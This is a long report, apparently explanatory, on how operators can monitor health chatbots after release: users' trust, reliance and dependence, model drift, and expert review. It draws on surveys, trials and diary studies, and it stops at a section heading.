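# Monitoring user dependence, trust and model performance over time in health chatbots reviewed by experts

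## What changes after a health chatbot is released

A health chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for medical information, care instructions or mental-health support, whether or not its maker built it for that. Monitoring one after release means following the people who use it, the answers it gives and any qualified people who check those answers. This is the job of the operator, which is the company, hospital or public body that runs the chatbot and can change, restrict or withdraw it.

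Many US adults already use chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to diagnose symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In an earlier poll, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% had done so in the past year. Among the health users in the June survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. These ratings measure satisfaction, and someone who cannot check an answer may find a wrong one just as helpful as a right one, which is a large part of why operators need other measurements.

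### Three kinds of system

Most of this use goes to general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT is the largest example with published figures. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week were asking it health questions in July 2026. The January figure, in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, was 230 million, based on the company's analysis of de-identified conversations. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and they count people, so the number of questions must be higher.

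Dedicated health or wellness chatbots are products built specifically for that purpose. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes them by their sustained health conversations, their use of what people disclose about themselves, and their potential to shape real decisions. ChatGPT already partly meets these criteria when a user connects their medical records. A current example of a dedicated product is Afu, an app that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group launched in June 2025. In September 2026, Ant announced 150 million users and nearly 20 million health consultations a day, according to Caijing's *蚂蚁阿福最新用户数达1.5亿* (2026). The 150 million figure is cumulative, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】螞蟻百靈開源醫療健康模型，多項評測達到開源SOTA* (2026), so it is not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count. There are also more than 100 smaller mental health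 products, according to industry estimates in Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*.

Some health chatbots give answers that a professional checks. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the electronic patient records at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The clinician who uses the assistant also checks its answers and decides what, if anything, reaches the patient. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, mostly to summarise records, find information and draft notes. Griot and colleagues deliberately left clinical outcomes out of the study, so their figures show that clinicians used the assistant but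 not how well they checked its answers.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word fragment is likely to come next. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce differently worded answers on the same day.

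The model receives more than the user's question. At Saint-Luc, the software first inserts the date, the clinician's role and the patient's allergies, conditions and medications. It then adds up to 20 clinical documents, stopping at 50,000 characters. This is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant material and gives it to the model before it answers. ChatGPT similarly runs a web search for health questions, said Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, in an interview with Kantrowitz in *OpenAI*. An answer can therefore change because a document or web page changed, even if the model stayed the same.

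The operator may not control the model either. Saint-Luc decides when its model changes because it runs a downloadable one, Qwen3-235B, on its own $400,000 server. Ant has its own model, LingSante, which also runs the video calls that Afu introduced in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Ant’s AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos* (2026). Other operators rent a model from a developer and send each question to the developer's computers. They write the instructions and choose the documents, but the developer decides when to revise or retire the model. Users of the same product may also get different models. In July 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant on its free plan and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to paying users.

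### One patient over eight weeks

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A woman starts taking sertraline, a common antidepressant, and asks a chatbot about it for eight weeks.

In week 1 she asks the chatbot whether nausea is normal, and it answers that nausea is common at first and usually eases. She half believes this, finds the same thing in the leaflet, and keeps taking the tablets. Her trust, meaning her attitude to the chatbot, is low at this point. She does show reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on its answer, but only after checking.

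In week 3 she asks about ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot replies that the combination raises the chance of stomach bleeding, a small risk for most people taking an occasional dose. She had a stomach ulcer some years ago but has never mentioned it, and she assumes "most people" includes her. Her interpretation, or what she takes the answer to mean, is wrong, although the answer itself is defensible. Liu and Liu warn that fluent conversation may lead people to mistake a probable suggestion for a medical certainty, and that they may mistake a sympathetic tone for professional accountability. In August 2026 Ant released a version of Afu for doctors that can create an AI double of a doctor to answer patients around the clock, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国のネット大手が｢AI医師｣サービスに続々参入*. A patient could also easily mistake the double's answer for the doctor's own opinion.

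Trust drift is a change in users' trust over repeated use without a matching change in the chatbot's accuracy. For example, by week 5 a user has stopped checking the chatbot's answers against a leaflet. Some of her added trust is earned, because the answers she checked were right, but she checked very few, and the rest comes from how the answers sound.

In week 6 she is asking several times a day, mostly for reassurance. She tries to go a weekend without the chatbot and fails, and she cancels a follow-up appointment because she feels she has already talked everything through. This is dependence, a pattern of use that the person finds hard to reduce or that displaces other people, care or obligations. Frequent use alone is not dependence, so someone who asks every morning about the day's dose and keeps her appointments is just a regular user. Displacement can be hard to judge from outside.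 The Hindustan Times article describes a psychology student who was seeing a therapist three times a week, took up two mental-health chatbots after the therapist suggested trying one, and then cut back on the sessions. That might be a sensible saving or the start of a problem, and a usage log would look the same in both cases.

In week 8 she feels well and asks whether she can stop. The chatbot tells her that people who have recovered can come off the drug, but leaves out that they should reduce the dose gradually with the prescriber's help. She stops that evening. This is over-reliance, which means acting on an answer when it is wrong. Liu and Liu cite real case reports of chatbots that encouraged people to taper psychiatric medication abruptly, which can bring on withdrawal or relapse.

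Trust and reliance often move together, as they did here, but not always. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) summarises a Gallup survey from late 2025, in which 14% of those who had used AI for health information in the past month were unable to pay for a doctor's visit. Someone in that position may act on an answer she doubts because she has nothing else to go on. Someone else may trust the chatbot and still ring the pharmacist every time. A trust questionnaire would misjudge how much each of them relies on the chatbot, so researchers measure reliance separately, by counting how often people follow right and wrong answers. Reviewing any single answer would also have missed what happened to the woman on sertraline. Reviewers would have to look at her trajectory, the course of her conversations over days or weeks.

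### Model drift and silent degradation

Suppose that in week 1 the same chatbot would have told her to taper. The difference is an example of model drift, a change over time in how well, or in what manner, the deployed system answers, whatever the cause. Despite the name, the model itself may be unchanged, since an edited instruction or an outdated record can cause drift just as a new version can. OpenAI warns users who connect their medical records that a drug may remain listed after they stop taking it. The Saint-Luc system addresses the same weakness by attaching a recording date to each item of patient data, so that the model can treat old entries with caution.

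Drift also includes improvement. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at recognising when someone needs urgent care, asking for context and explaining uncertainty. Five weeks later, OpenAI launched the connected health feature and claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol was stronger still. Eight weeks of conversations can easily span both announcements. If the claims are right, users benefited, but those who had learned how far to trust the old answers were now reading different ones. Any accuracy figure from May also described a system that many users no longer had.

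Operators worry most about silent degradation, a fall in quality that produces no error message or complaint and that they find only by looking for it. The week-8 answer, for example, arrived on time, in good English and in a kind tone, and the woman who received it was satisfied. Liu and Liu propose adverse-event reporting and periodic audits to remedy drift after deployment. The audits seem more useful for silent degradation, because people don't report answers that look fine to them.

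### Four modes of expert review

In expert review, qualified people check a chatbot's answers. The phrase "reviewed by doctors" can describe very different arrangements, and the week-8 answer shows how much the operator's choice of arrangement matters.

| Mode of review | What the expert reads | What happens to the week-8 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user sees the answer | Every answer, while the user waits | The expert can add the missing advice about tapering |
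| Afterwards | Every answer, hours or days later | The expert can send a correction, but she may already have stopped the tablets |
| Of a sample | A share of the answers, ideally drawn at random | Probably nobody reads it, though the operator learns roughly how often such errors occur |
| Of escalated cases only | Answers that a user, a filter or a member of staff passes on | Nobody reads it, because neither she nor a filter for crisis language noticed anything wrong |

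Having experts review each answer before the user sees it protects the individual best, but it does not scale. If experts spent one minute on each of Afu's nearly 20 million daily consultations, the work would take about 42,000 people working eight hours a day. Afu instead lets users ask an online doctor in one of 16 specialties to review the conversation, according to Exame's *App chinês de saúde passa a responder dúvidas por videochamada com IA* (2026). Ant gave no error rate for the new video calls, according to the same article, so users have little basis for deciding whether to ask for a review. At Talkspace, a digital-therapy company, therapists oversee the chatbot Tee and can direct a person in crisis to an emergency room or send police to check on them. Both arrangements depend on a person or a filter recognising that a case needs attention.

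Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in October, reports that 47% of respondents to the June survey were open to AI making a diagnosis if a human does a final review, and only 3% to AI doing it alone. Yet a quarter of the same sample use chatbots to diagnose their own symptoms, normally with nobody reviewing the answer. This is not quite a contradiction, because the first question concerns what a healthcare provider may do and the second concerns what people do for themselves. But it suggests that many people use chatbots in a way they would not accept from a clinic.

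### Why a test before release cannot settle the matter

Operators test their health chatbots. OpenAI, for example, works with hundreds of physicians to write realistic scenarios and scoring rules, and physicians tried out its connected health feature extensively before launch. Such testing can show that a particular version answers particular questions well, but not how people will use it. When OpenAI first gave a limited group a separate health space within ChatGPT, more than 70% of the group's health conversations took place outside it, so a test confined to that space would have missed most of them.

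Users after release also differ from users in a trial. The 28 physicians in the Saint-Luc pilot held 482 conversations in a month, about 17 each. After release across the hospital, the average was about three per user per month. Some of the 1,028 users presumably joined late, so the true gap is probably smaller. Voluntary feedback also fell, which Griot and colleagues attribute to people no longer reporting problems once a tool becomes routine. An operator who counted complaints would therefore have seen fewer of them, whether or not the answers had improved.

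Changes in user behavior, trust and model performance can be confused in other ways too. By week 8 the woman on sertraline asks riskier questions than in week 1 and no longer checks the replies, so an unchanged chatbot can do more harm. A new version with a warmer tone may raise trust scores without being any more accurate. If users escalate fewer cases because they trust the chatbot more, the experts see fewer errors.

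Expert reviewers also change over time: they tire, leave, and are prone to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Suppose experts read 1,000 answers before users see them. At launch, 50 of the answers are wrong and the experts catch 80% of those, so they log 40 errors and miss 10. A year later, 80 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the experts, now used to the system, catch half. The number of logged errors is still 40, but the number that reach users has risen from 10 to 40.

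## How trust, reliance and interpretation are measured over repeated use

Expert reviewers can stop reading answers closely without any change in the number of errors they log, and users can do the same without any change in their satisfaction scores. To detect this in users, operators can give them a trust questionnaire every few weeks or study what they do after reading an answer.

Users' trust in a model and their reliance on it do not always change together. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment with a tool that shows a language model's claims about research papers beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when they used the tool, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on the model. Because the sample was small and the task was unrelated to health, this is weak evidence that reliance stayed the same. It is still a good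 reason not to treat a falling trust score as proof that users have become more careful.

### Trust scales

The most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, predates today's chatbots and was written for automated systems in general. Users rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) includes expert criticism of how the scale was developed, for instance that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements as questionnaire items.

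Five of the scale's 12 statements measure distrust, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023). Researchers can reverse those five ratings and add all 12 into one score, but this mixes two attitudes. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that trust and distrust behaved as two separate factors. Suppose a patient finds her chatbot more useful after two months and raises each of the seven trust ratings by one point. She has also caught it in a mistake, so her distrust ratings rise by seven points in total. Her combined score stays the same even though both her trust and her distrust have increased. Operators who track the scale over time should therefore keep separate scores for trust and distrust.

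Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the scale also skews towards positive ratings. A constant skew would matter less for a trend than for a single reading, but users who start near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

Newer scales fit health chatbots better. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adapts 11 items from a questionnaire about online legal advice. The items cover beliefs about the chatbot (whether it is competent, honest and well-meaning) and willingness to count on it, share personal details with it and follow its advice. Participants gave higher ratings on the beliefs than on willingness, a difference that an overall average would hide. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* offers eight items specific to language models and proposes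 using them to monitor changes in trust over time. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) separates cognitive from affective trust, roughly whether the chatbot seems capable and whether it seems to care. That distinction would be useful after an update that changed only the chatbot's tone.

Mental-health researchers also borrow scales of the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between client and therapist. Xu (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, describes two digital versions that are scored in opposite directions. A low score means a strong alliance on the Digital Working Alliance Inventory but a weak one on the mobile Agnew Relationship Measure. An operator who switched from one to the other during monitoring would need to account for this. Reversing the scores would not make every pair of scales comparable, because two trust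 scales can measure different things. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) reports such a difference between the Jian scale and another trust scale.

### Asking the same people again

*Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024) notes that people who repeatedly take the same survey tire of it and anchor on their earlier answers. Either effect could keep scores flat while attitudes change. Shorter questionnaires reduce the burden on respondents, and *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* validates a short form of the Jian scale.

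*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found that some items on its trust scale worked differently across nationalities, so people with the same level of trust could give different ratings. Operators should therefore be wary of comparing raw scores between countries. A similar problem could arise over time if a user takes "reliable" to mean "answers quickly" in week 1 and "has never misled me" in week 8.

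It is still worth following the same people over time, because a single survey cannot show how repeated use affects trust. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat on topics that included health, and use was the strongest predictor of trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) also found a link between use and trust among 115 mostly young adults, though those who understood the technology better trusted it less. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more while those who don't drop out. Even if the same people come to trust a chatbot more, the chatbot may have improved, so the operator needs accuracy figures for the same weeks before calling the change trust drift.

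### The arithmetic of reliance

Reliance measures compare what people did with right answers and what they did with wrong ones:

- Over-reliance = wrong answers acted on ÷ all wrong answers
- Under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers
- Gap = share of right answers acted on − share of wrong answers acted on

The gap between how often people follow a chatbot's right answers and how often they follow its wrong ones shows whether their trust tracks its accuracy. The gap is 100 percentage points for people who follow every right answer and no wrong ones, and zero for people who follow every answer or none.

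Suppose a group of users receives 100 answers in month one and another 100 in month three, and that 10 are wrong each time.

| | Month one | Month three |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 81 of 90 (90%) | 88 of 90 (97.8%) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 2 of 90 (2.2%) |
| Wrong answers followed (over-reliance) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| All answers followed | 88 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
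| Gap | 20 points | 7.8 points |

Acceptance has risen from 88% to 97%, which an operator might take for success. But the gap between how often users accept right and wrong answers has shrunk to less than half its earlier size, so they now distinguish less between the two.

That doesn't automatically make them worse off. In month one they handled 84 of the 100 answers well, by following 81 right ones and rejecting three wrong ones. In month three they handled 89 well. When most answers are right, following nearly all of them does well by this count, but whether it is a good strategy depends on how much harm the mistakes cause. The harm from following two more wrong answers about stopping a drug could easily outweigh the benefit of following seven more correct tips about sleep, so operators should calculate the figures separately for high-risk topics.

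Ten wrong answers are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. By a standard calculation, 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%, and 9 out of 10 with one from about 60% to 98%. To reliably detect a real rise from 70% to 90%, an operator would need roughly 60 wrong answers in each month. At a 10% error rate, that means about 600 answers a month with a known outcome, and more if a few people supply many of them.

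Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, applied these formulas to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. Each worker read four mock WhatsApp exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice in each. Right and wrong advice was balanced across the study. On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers followed 84.7% of right answers and 58.7% of wrong ones, a gap of 26 percentage points. On questions where official guidance clashed with village life, they followed 61.7% of wrong answers, and the gap was slightly smaller.

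The chatbot's voice mattered far more than the question's difficulty. When routine advice came as a story about a fellow health worker, the workers followed 90% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones. When it came in the formal voice of the health department, they followed 9.1% of wrong answers and 90.5% of right ones. Yet the storytelling version won 53 of its 61 preference comparisons, while the health department version won only 11. An operator who chose the design by user ratings would therefore have picked the version that led workers to follow more wrong answers and fewer right ones. The exact percentages are uncertain (the 9.1% appears to be one answer out of 11), and the workers only stated what they would do. They also have training that most patients lack.

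People sometimes agree with a model's correct answer because they already knew it, and researchers can identify these cases by asking for an unaided answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a model's help. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who had been right resisted its incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, even though physicians gave up some correct answers.

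The evidence on lay people is thinner. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) cites an experiment by Shekar and colleagues (2025) in which participants, including those with medical expertise, tended to prefer a language model's medical answers to doctors' answers when they did not know the source of each. But this preference does not show how often patients over-rely on a model by acting on its wrong answers.

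Operators can't easily calculate one from live use either, because they would need experts to judge which answers were wrong and would need to know what each user did next. Planting wrong answers in a live health service would be indefensible. It is more realistic to plant them for a panel of consenting volunteers, provided that the operator tells the volunteers about the errors afterwards, as Wadhwa and colleagues did.

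### Signals in the logs

Logs are cheaper than panels and cover every user, but each signal has more than one explanation.

| Change in the log | Possible sign of growing trust | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| More users report doing what the answer advised | They act on the chatbot's word | A doctor or leaflet gave the same advice |
| Fewer repeated questions | They accept the first answer | They have recovered, or ask elsewhere |
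| Fewer requests for a human | They no longer want a second opinion | The button has moved, or the last wait was too long |
| Fewer clicks on sources | They have stopped checking | They check in another window, or know the source already |

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting can reveal over-reliance on a chatbot. They gave 77 people a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan, and planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies. In the trip-planning task, people who let more errors through typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who let fewer through did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. In the quiz, people who let more errors through kept going back to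 the chatbot's answer for each decision.

Nine people showed another pattern, which is more relevant to health. They paused, typed follow-up questions that challenged the chatbot, and then accepted its error anyway. An operator who counted follow-up questions as healthy scepticism would have misjudged them. Liu and colleagues caution that time pressure, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same traces. People also don't usually paste health advice, such as an ibuprofen dose, into a document, so an operator would have to establish separately which traces go with over-reliance on health advice.

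What counts as one instance of reliance is uncertain. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that in classic reliance studies, people accept or override a single recommendation, whereas chatbot users rephrase questions and combine parts of several replies. If a woman taking sertraline decides to stop her tablets after using a chatbot, the sensible unit is probably that decision, together with every message relevant to it.

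### Three four-week studies

Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 young Swedes and Norwegians who used My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, for four weeks in 2024. The participants answered open-ended surveys after one week, midway and at the end, and 25 completed all three. Some found the chatbot more natural to use over time. Others grew more critical as they noticed its inaccuracies, its advertising or how little they knew about what happened to their data. Several said they would stop using it after the study.

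My AI is not a health chatbot, and the researchers recruited participants through their own networks. Still, an average can hide this kind of split. If trust rises by a point for ten users and falls by a point for ten others, the average stays flat even though half the group may be heading for over-reliance. Operators would do better to report how many users moved in each direction.

The study closest to real health use is *More than Decision Support* (2026), by Cao, Ji and colleagues. Twenty-five patients in China, with conditions ranging from a perforated eardrum to breast cancer, used whichever chatbots they liked for four weeks. They kept a daily diary of what they asked, how much they trusted the reply and whether it affected their decisions, and then gave an interview. A kidney-stone patient who had rarely used such tools wrote that she had first seen the chatbot as a machine reciting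 rules. By her 25th entry, it felt like "an old friend who understands my troubles". A patient with a knee condition complained on day 3 that the advice contradicted the previous day's.

Patients were generally more positive about answers on diet, exercise and rehabilitation than about answers to specialised questions. A single trust score would not show this difference. The sample was young, with a mean age of 25. Of 42 recruits, seven left and the researchers excluded ten whose diaries were too thin or off-topic, and these 17 people might have differed from those who remained. Participants earned $1.50 for each diary entry that recorded a consultation and nothing for a day without one, so the diaries are a poor guide to how often patients would normally ask.

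In Xu's diary study, 26 university students used two mental-health chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, for two weeks each. Eighteen reported a bond or "light bond" with at least one of them, including students with low and high well-being scores. Bonding depended partly on how well the chatbot's style suited the student. Wysa let users lead the conversation, while Woebot led it and offered preset replies, and students differed in which they liked. Such a bond is different from trust in the advice or emotional dependence. Both products ran mostly on fixed scripts in 2022 and 2023, so the result may not apply to chatbots that write their own replies.

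These studies relied on self-reports, and none calculated over-reliance. They show that feelings towards a chatbot can change within weeks, but they don't establish a general rise in trust. Such a rise wouldn't necessarily be a bad sign. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time while recognising its flaws.

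### Whether users understand the answer

The woman on sertraline assumed that "most people" included her, despite her past stomach ulcer. If she then took ibuprofen, she would count in the reliance table as someone who followed a right answer. Misreadings like hers fall in the table's most reassuring row, so operators have to test for them separately.

Zhou and colleagues tested disclaimers by showing 500 US adults the same five health conversations with ChatGPT. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". The others first read a set of cards, each describing a risk with an example. The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but people became no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. The experiment did not test whether people could spot a wrong answer, so the lower trust could reflect sound judgement or blanket suspicion. It also took only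 about 24 minutes, so the effect might fade after a month of use.

Marks of approval can have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which certification raised people's trust in a system before they used it and made them less vigilant. The physicians described above reacted similarly to citations. When advice came with a supporting citation, their adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, but physicians seem to have taken a citation as a sign that the matter was settled. Patients could easily interpret a "verified" badge the same way.

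An operator can test understanding by asking users to restate the advice in their own words, a method clinicians call teach-back. For the ibuprofen answer, the operator might ask a user what she will do now, whether "most people" includes her and why, and how likely she thinks a bleed is. A pharmacist decides beforehand what a correct restatement must contain. Suppose 100 volunteers take part, 20 of whom have had an ulcer. If 15 of those 20 think an occasional dose is low-risk for them, the wording did not adequately warn the people who most needed it, even if 92 of the 100 correctly say that such a dose is low-risk for most people. The chatbot should then ask about ulcers before answering.

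The same method works for badges and personas. Before their main study, Wadhwa and colleagues asked five health workers who was speaking through each chatbot, and all five said the government was speaking through the health department version. This was the desired result for an experiment on authority, but it would be a warning for a company whose chatbot only sounds official. An operator that advertises review by doctors could ask users who they think checked a particular answer, and when. If doctors read only a sample of answers, a user who believes a doctor read that one has misunderstood the safeguard.

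Restating an answer makes people think about it, so the operator should not measure reliance in the volunteers who restate answers. The operator should repeat the test with long-standing users, who may skim answers that newcomers read in full. If an expert visibly corrects an answer between tests, the operator should record the correction, since it may change patients' trust.

### What happened outside the chat

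Chatbot logs don't show what users do after they close the app, such as whether they take a tablet, call a pharmacist or ask a relative. In Cao and colleagues' study, 12 of the 25 patients used more than one chatbot, including three who used eight. The researchers may have encouraged this by giving everyone a list of available tools, but one patient said she was reluctant to rely on a single model. The operator of any one of those chatbots couldn't tell whether a patient had accepted the first reply or compared it with answers elsewhere.

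The log also omits patients' conversations with their doctors. Another patient used a chatbot's answer to decide on only one round of a treatment her doctor had recommended, then confirmed the plan with the doctor. The chatbot's operator would have seen her apparently overriding medical advice, but not the conversation that made her decision safe.

Operators can fill part of this gap by asking users a few days later what they did and whom else they consulted. The replies also need checking. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified everything a language model produced, yet accepted its summaries uncritically. With patients' consent, a hospital could compare their replies with prescription and appointment records. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such records unless the user has chosen to connect them.

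## What studies have found about dependence on chatbots

The woman on sertraline had become dependent on her chatbot by week 6, but her behaviour combined several patterns with different causes. Researchers have studied some of these patterns far more than others.

### Attachment, reassurance and handing over decisions

Emotional attachment is a bond with the chatbot itself. An attached user misses the chatbot when it is unavailable and may come to prefer it to people. Most of the findings below concern attachment, which researchers have measured with questionnaires.

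Users can also come to depend on a chatbot for repeated reassurance without feeling any affection for it. Someone who notices a palpitation asks whether it is dangerous, feels better for an hour, then doubts the answer and asks again. She learns from each round of relief that asking is the way to stop worrying, so she gets less practice at letting the worry pass. A chatbot suits this cycle unusually well because it is available at 3 a.m. and words its answers a little differently each time, so she may find a new phrase to worry about. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye et al., 2026) cites theoretical work arguing that general-purpose chatbots may reinforce reassurance-seeking and avoidance in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The argument is plausible, but it rests on what clinicians know about anxiety, and none of the studies below counted how often people asked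 about the same symptom.

A patient may also hand over decisions she used to make, or lose a skill such as working out her insulin dose for a meal. In one of the studies below, researchers asked people whether they relied on AI for important decisions, but none of the studies tested whether people had lost a skill. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* that heavy reliance on a mental-health chatbot may erode people's confidence in managing their own emotions. Their viewpoint article, from a medical school, presents no new data on this.

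### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial that measured attachment in people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The 981 people who completed the trial exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

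The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each person a type of conversation. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received an impersonal one, such as how to budget, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

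The trial measured four outcomes, all with questionnaires. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reports the averages at the first measurement.

| Outcome | What it captures | Scale | First average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling alone or isolated | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
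| Emotional dependence | Distress when separated from the chatbot, and a sense of needing it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences | 1 to 5 | 1.20 |

The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week 1, so the results leave out anything that changed in the first few days.

In their revised paper, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions. The first version, from March 2025, had reported that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, and that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier. Operators who chose a voice because of those results have reason to reconsider.

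The earlier analysis also compared people in different conditions after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot, even though the condition itself affected how long they used it. This weakness is easy to repeat with usage data. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16, so a text user who spent six minutes a day was keener than most of her group, while an engaging-voice user who spent the same time was typical of hers. Comparing the two could make text look more likely to cause dependence even if the format had no effect.

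Design may still matter despite the revised result, because participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. An engaging voice might have more effect on someone who talks to it for two hours every night. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not test whether having one causes dependence. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Separating those explanations from the chatbot's effect would have required a comparison group with another activity, such as the word games that *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave to people who were not assigned to the companion chatbot Replika.

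Across study conditions, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. In the first version's analysis, the amount of use was more strongly associated with dependence than with any other outcome. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it, but the researchers asked about trust only at the end, so they couldn't tell which came first.

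### Why heavier use may not be the cause

The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how many extra minutes to spend. Suppose a man's relationship ends in the second week. He becomes lonelier, sees fewer of the couple's friends and talks to the chatbot late into the night. His data would show heavy use alongside a bad outcome even if the chatbot had not harmed him, or had helped him. Adjusting for how lonely he was on day 1 would not account for this, because the break-up came later.

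Dependence may cause heavy use as well as result from it, because a person who already feels she needs the chatbot will spend more time with it. Researchers could separate these two explanations by randomly assigning people to different amounts of use and checking that they kept to those amounts.

Dropout adds another uncertainty. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that the trial recruited 2,539 people, so fewer than four in ten finished. People who found the daily sessions dull or upsetting may have left, and the results describe only those who stayed.

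### Heavy users on ChatGPT itself

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users, mainly those who spoke to it through Advanced Voice Mode. To analyse more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, they used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each one, such as whether the user was seeking support or expressing affection, and whether the chatbot had used a pet name. They compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

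Even among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, most people almost never triggered most of these emotional signals. The signals appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Similarly, in the trial, the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most, roughly 98 people, showed significant rises in dependence and problematic use and a significant fall in socialising.

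The researchers followed the power users over three months and fitted a trend line to the signals of each person who had used the service on at least 14 days. Most lines were flat or fell, but a small group's rose. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy users' use generally becomes more emotional over time. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or something in the person's life caused the increases.

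The signals are also only a rough guide to dependence. A person can seek support from a chatbot one evening and be fine without it the next. The team had checked its classifiers on a small set of internal examples, although the signals did correlate with users' answers to a survey of about 4,000 people. Only a minority of respondents in either group regarded ChatGPT as a friend. OpenAI employees co-wrote both this paper and the one reporting the trial. This gave the researchers data that outsiders lack, but it also means that the company helped study its own product.

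### Attachment without measured dependence

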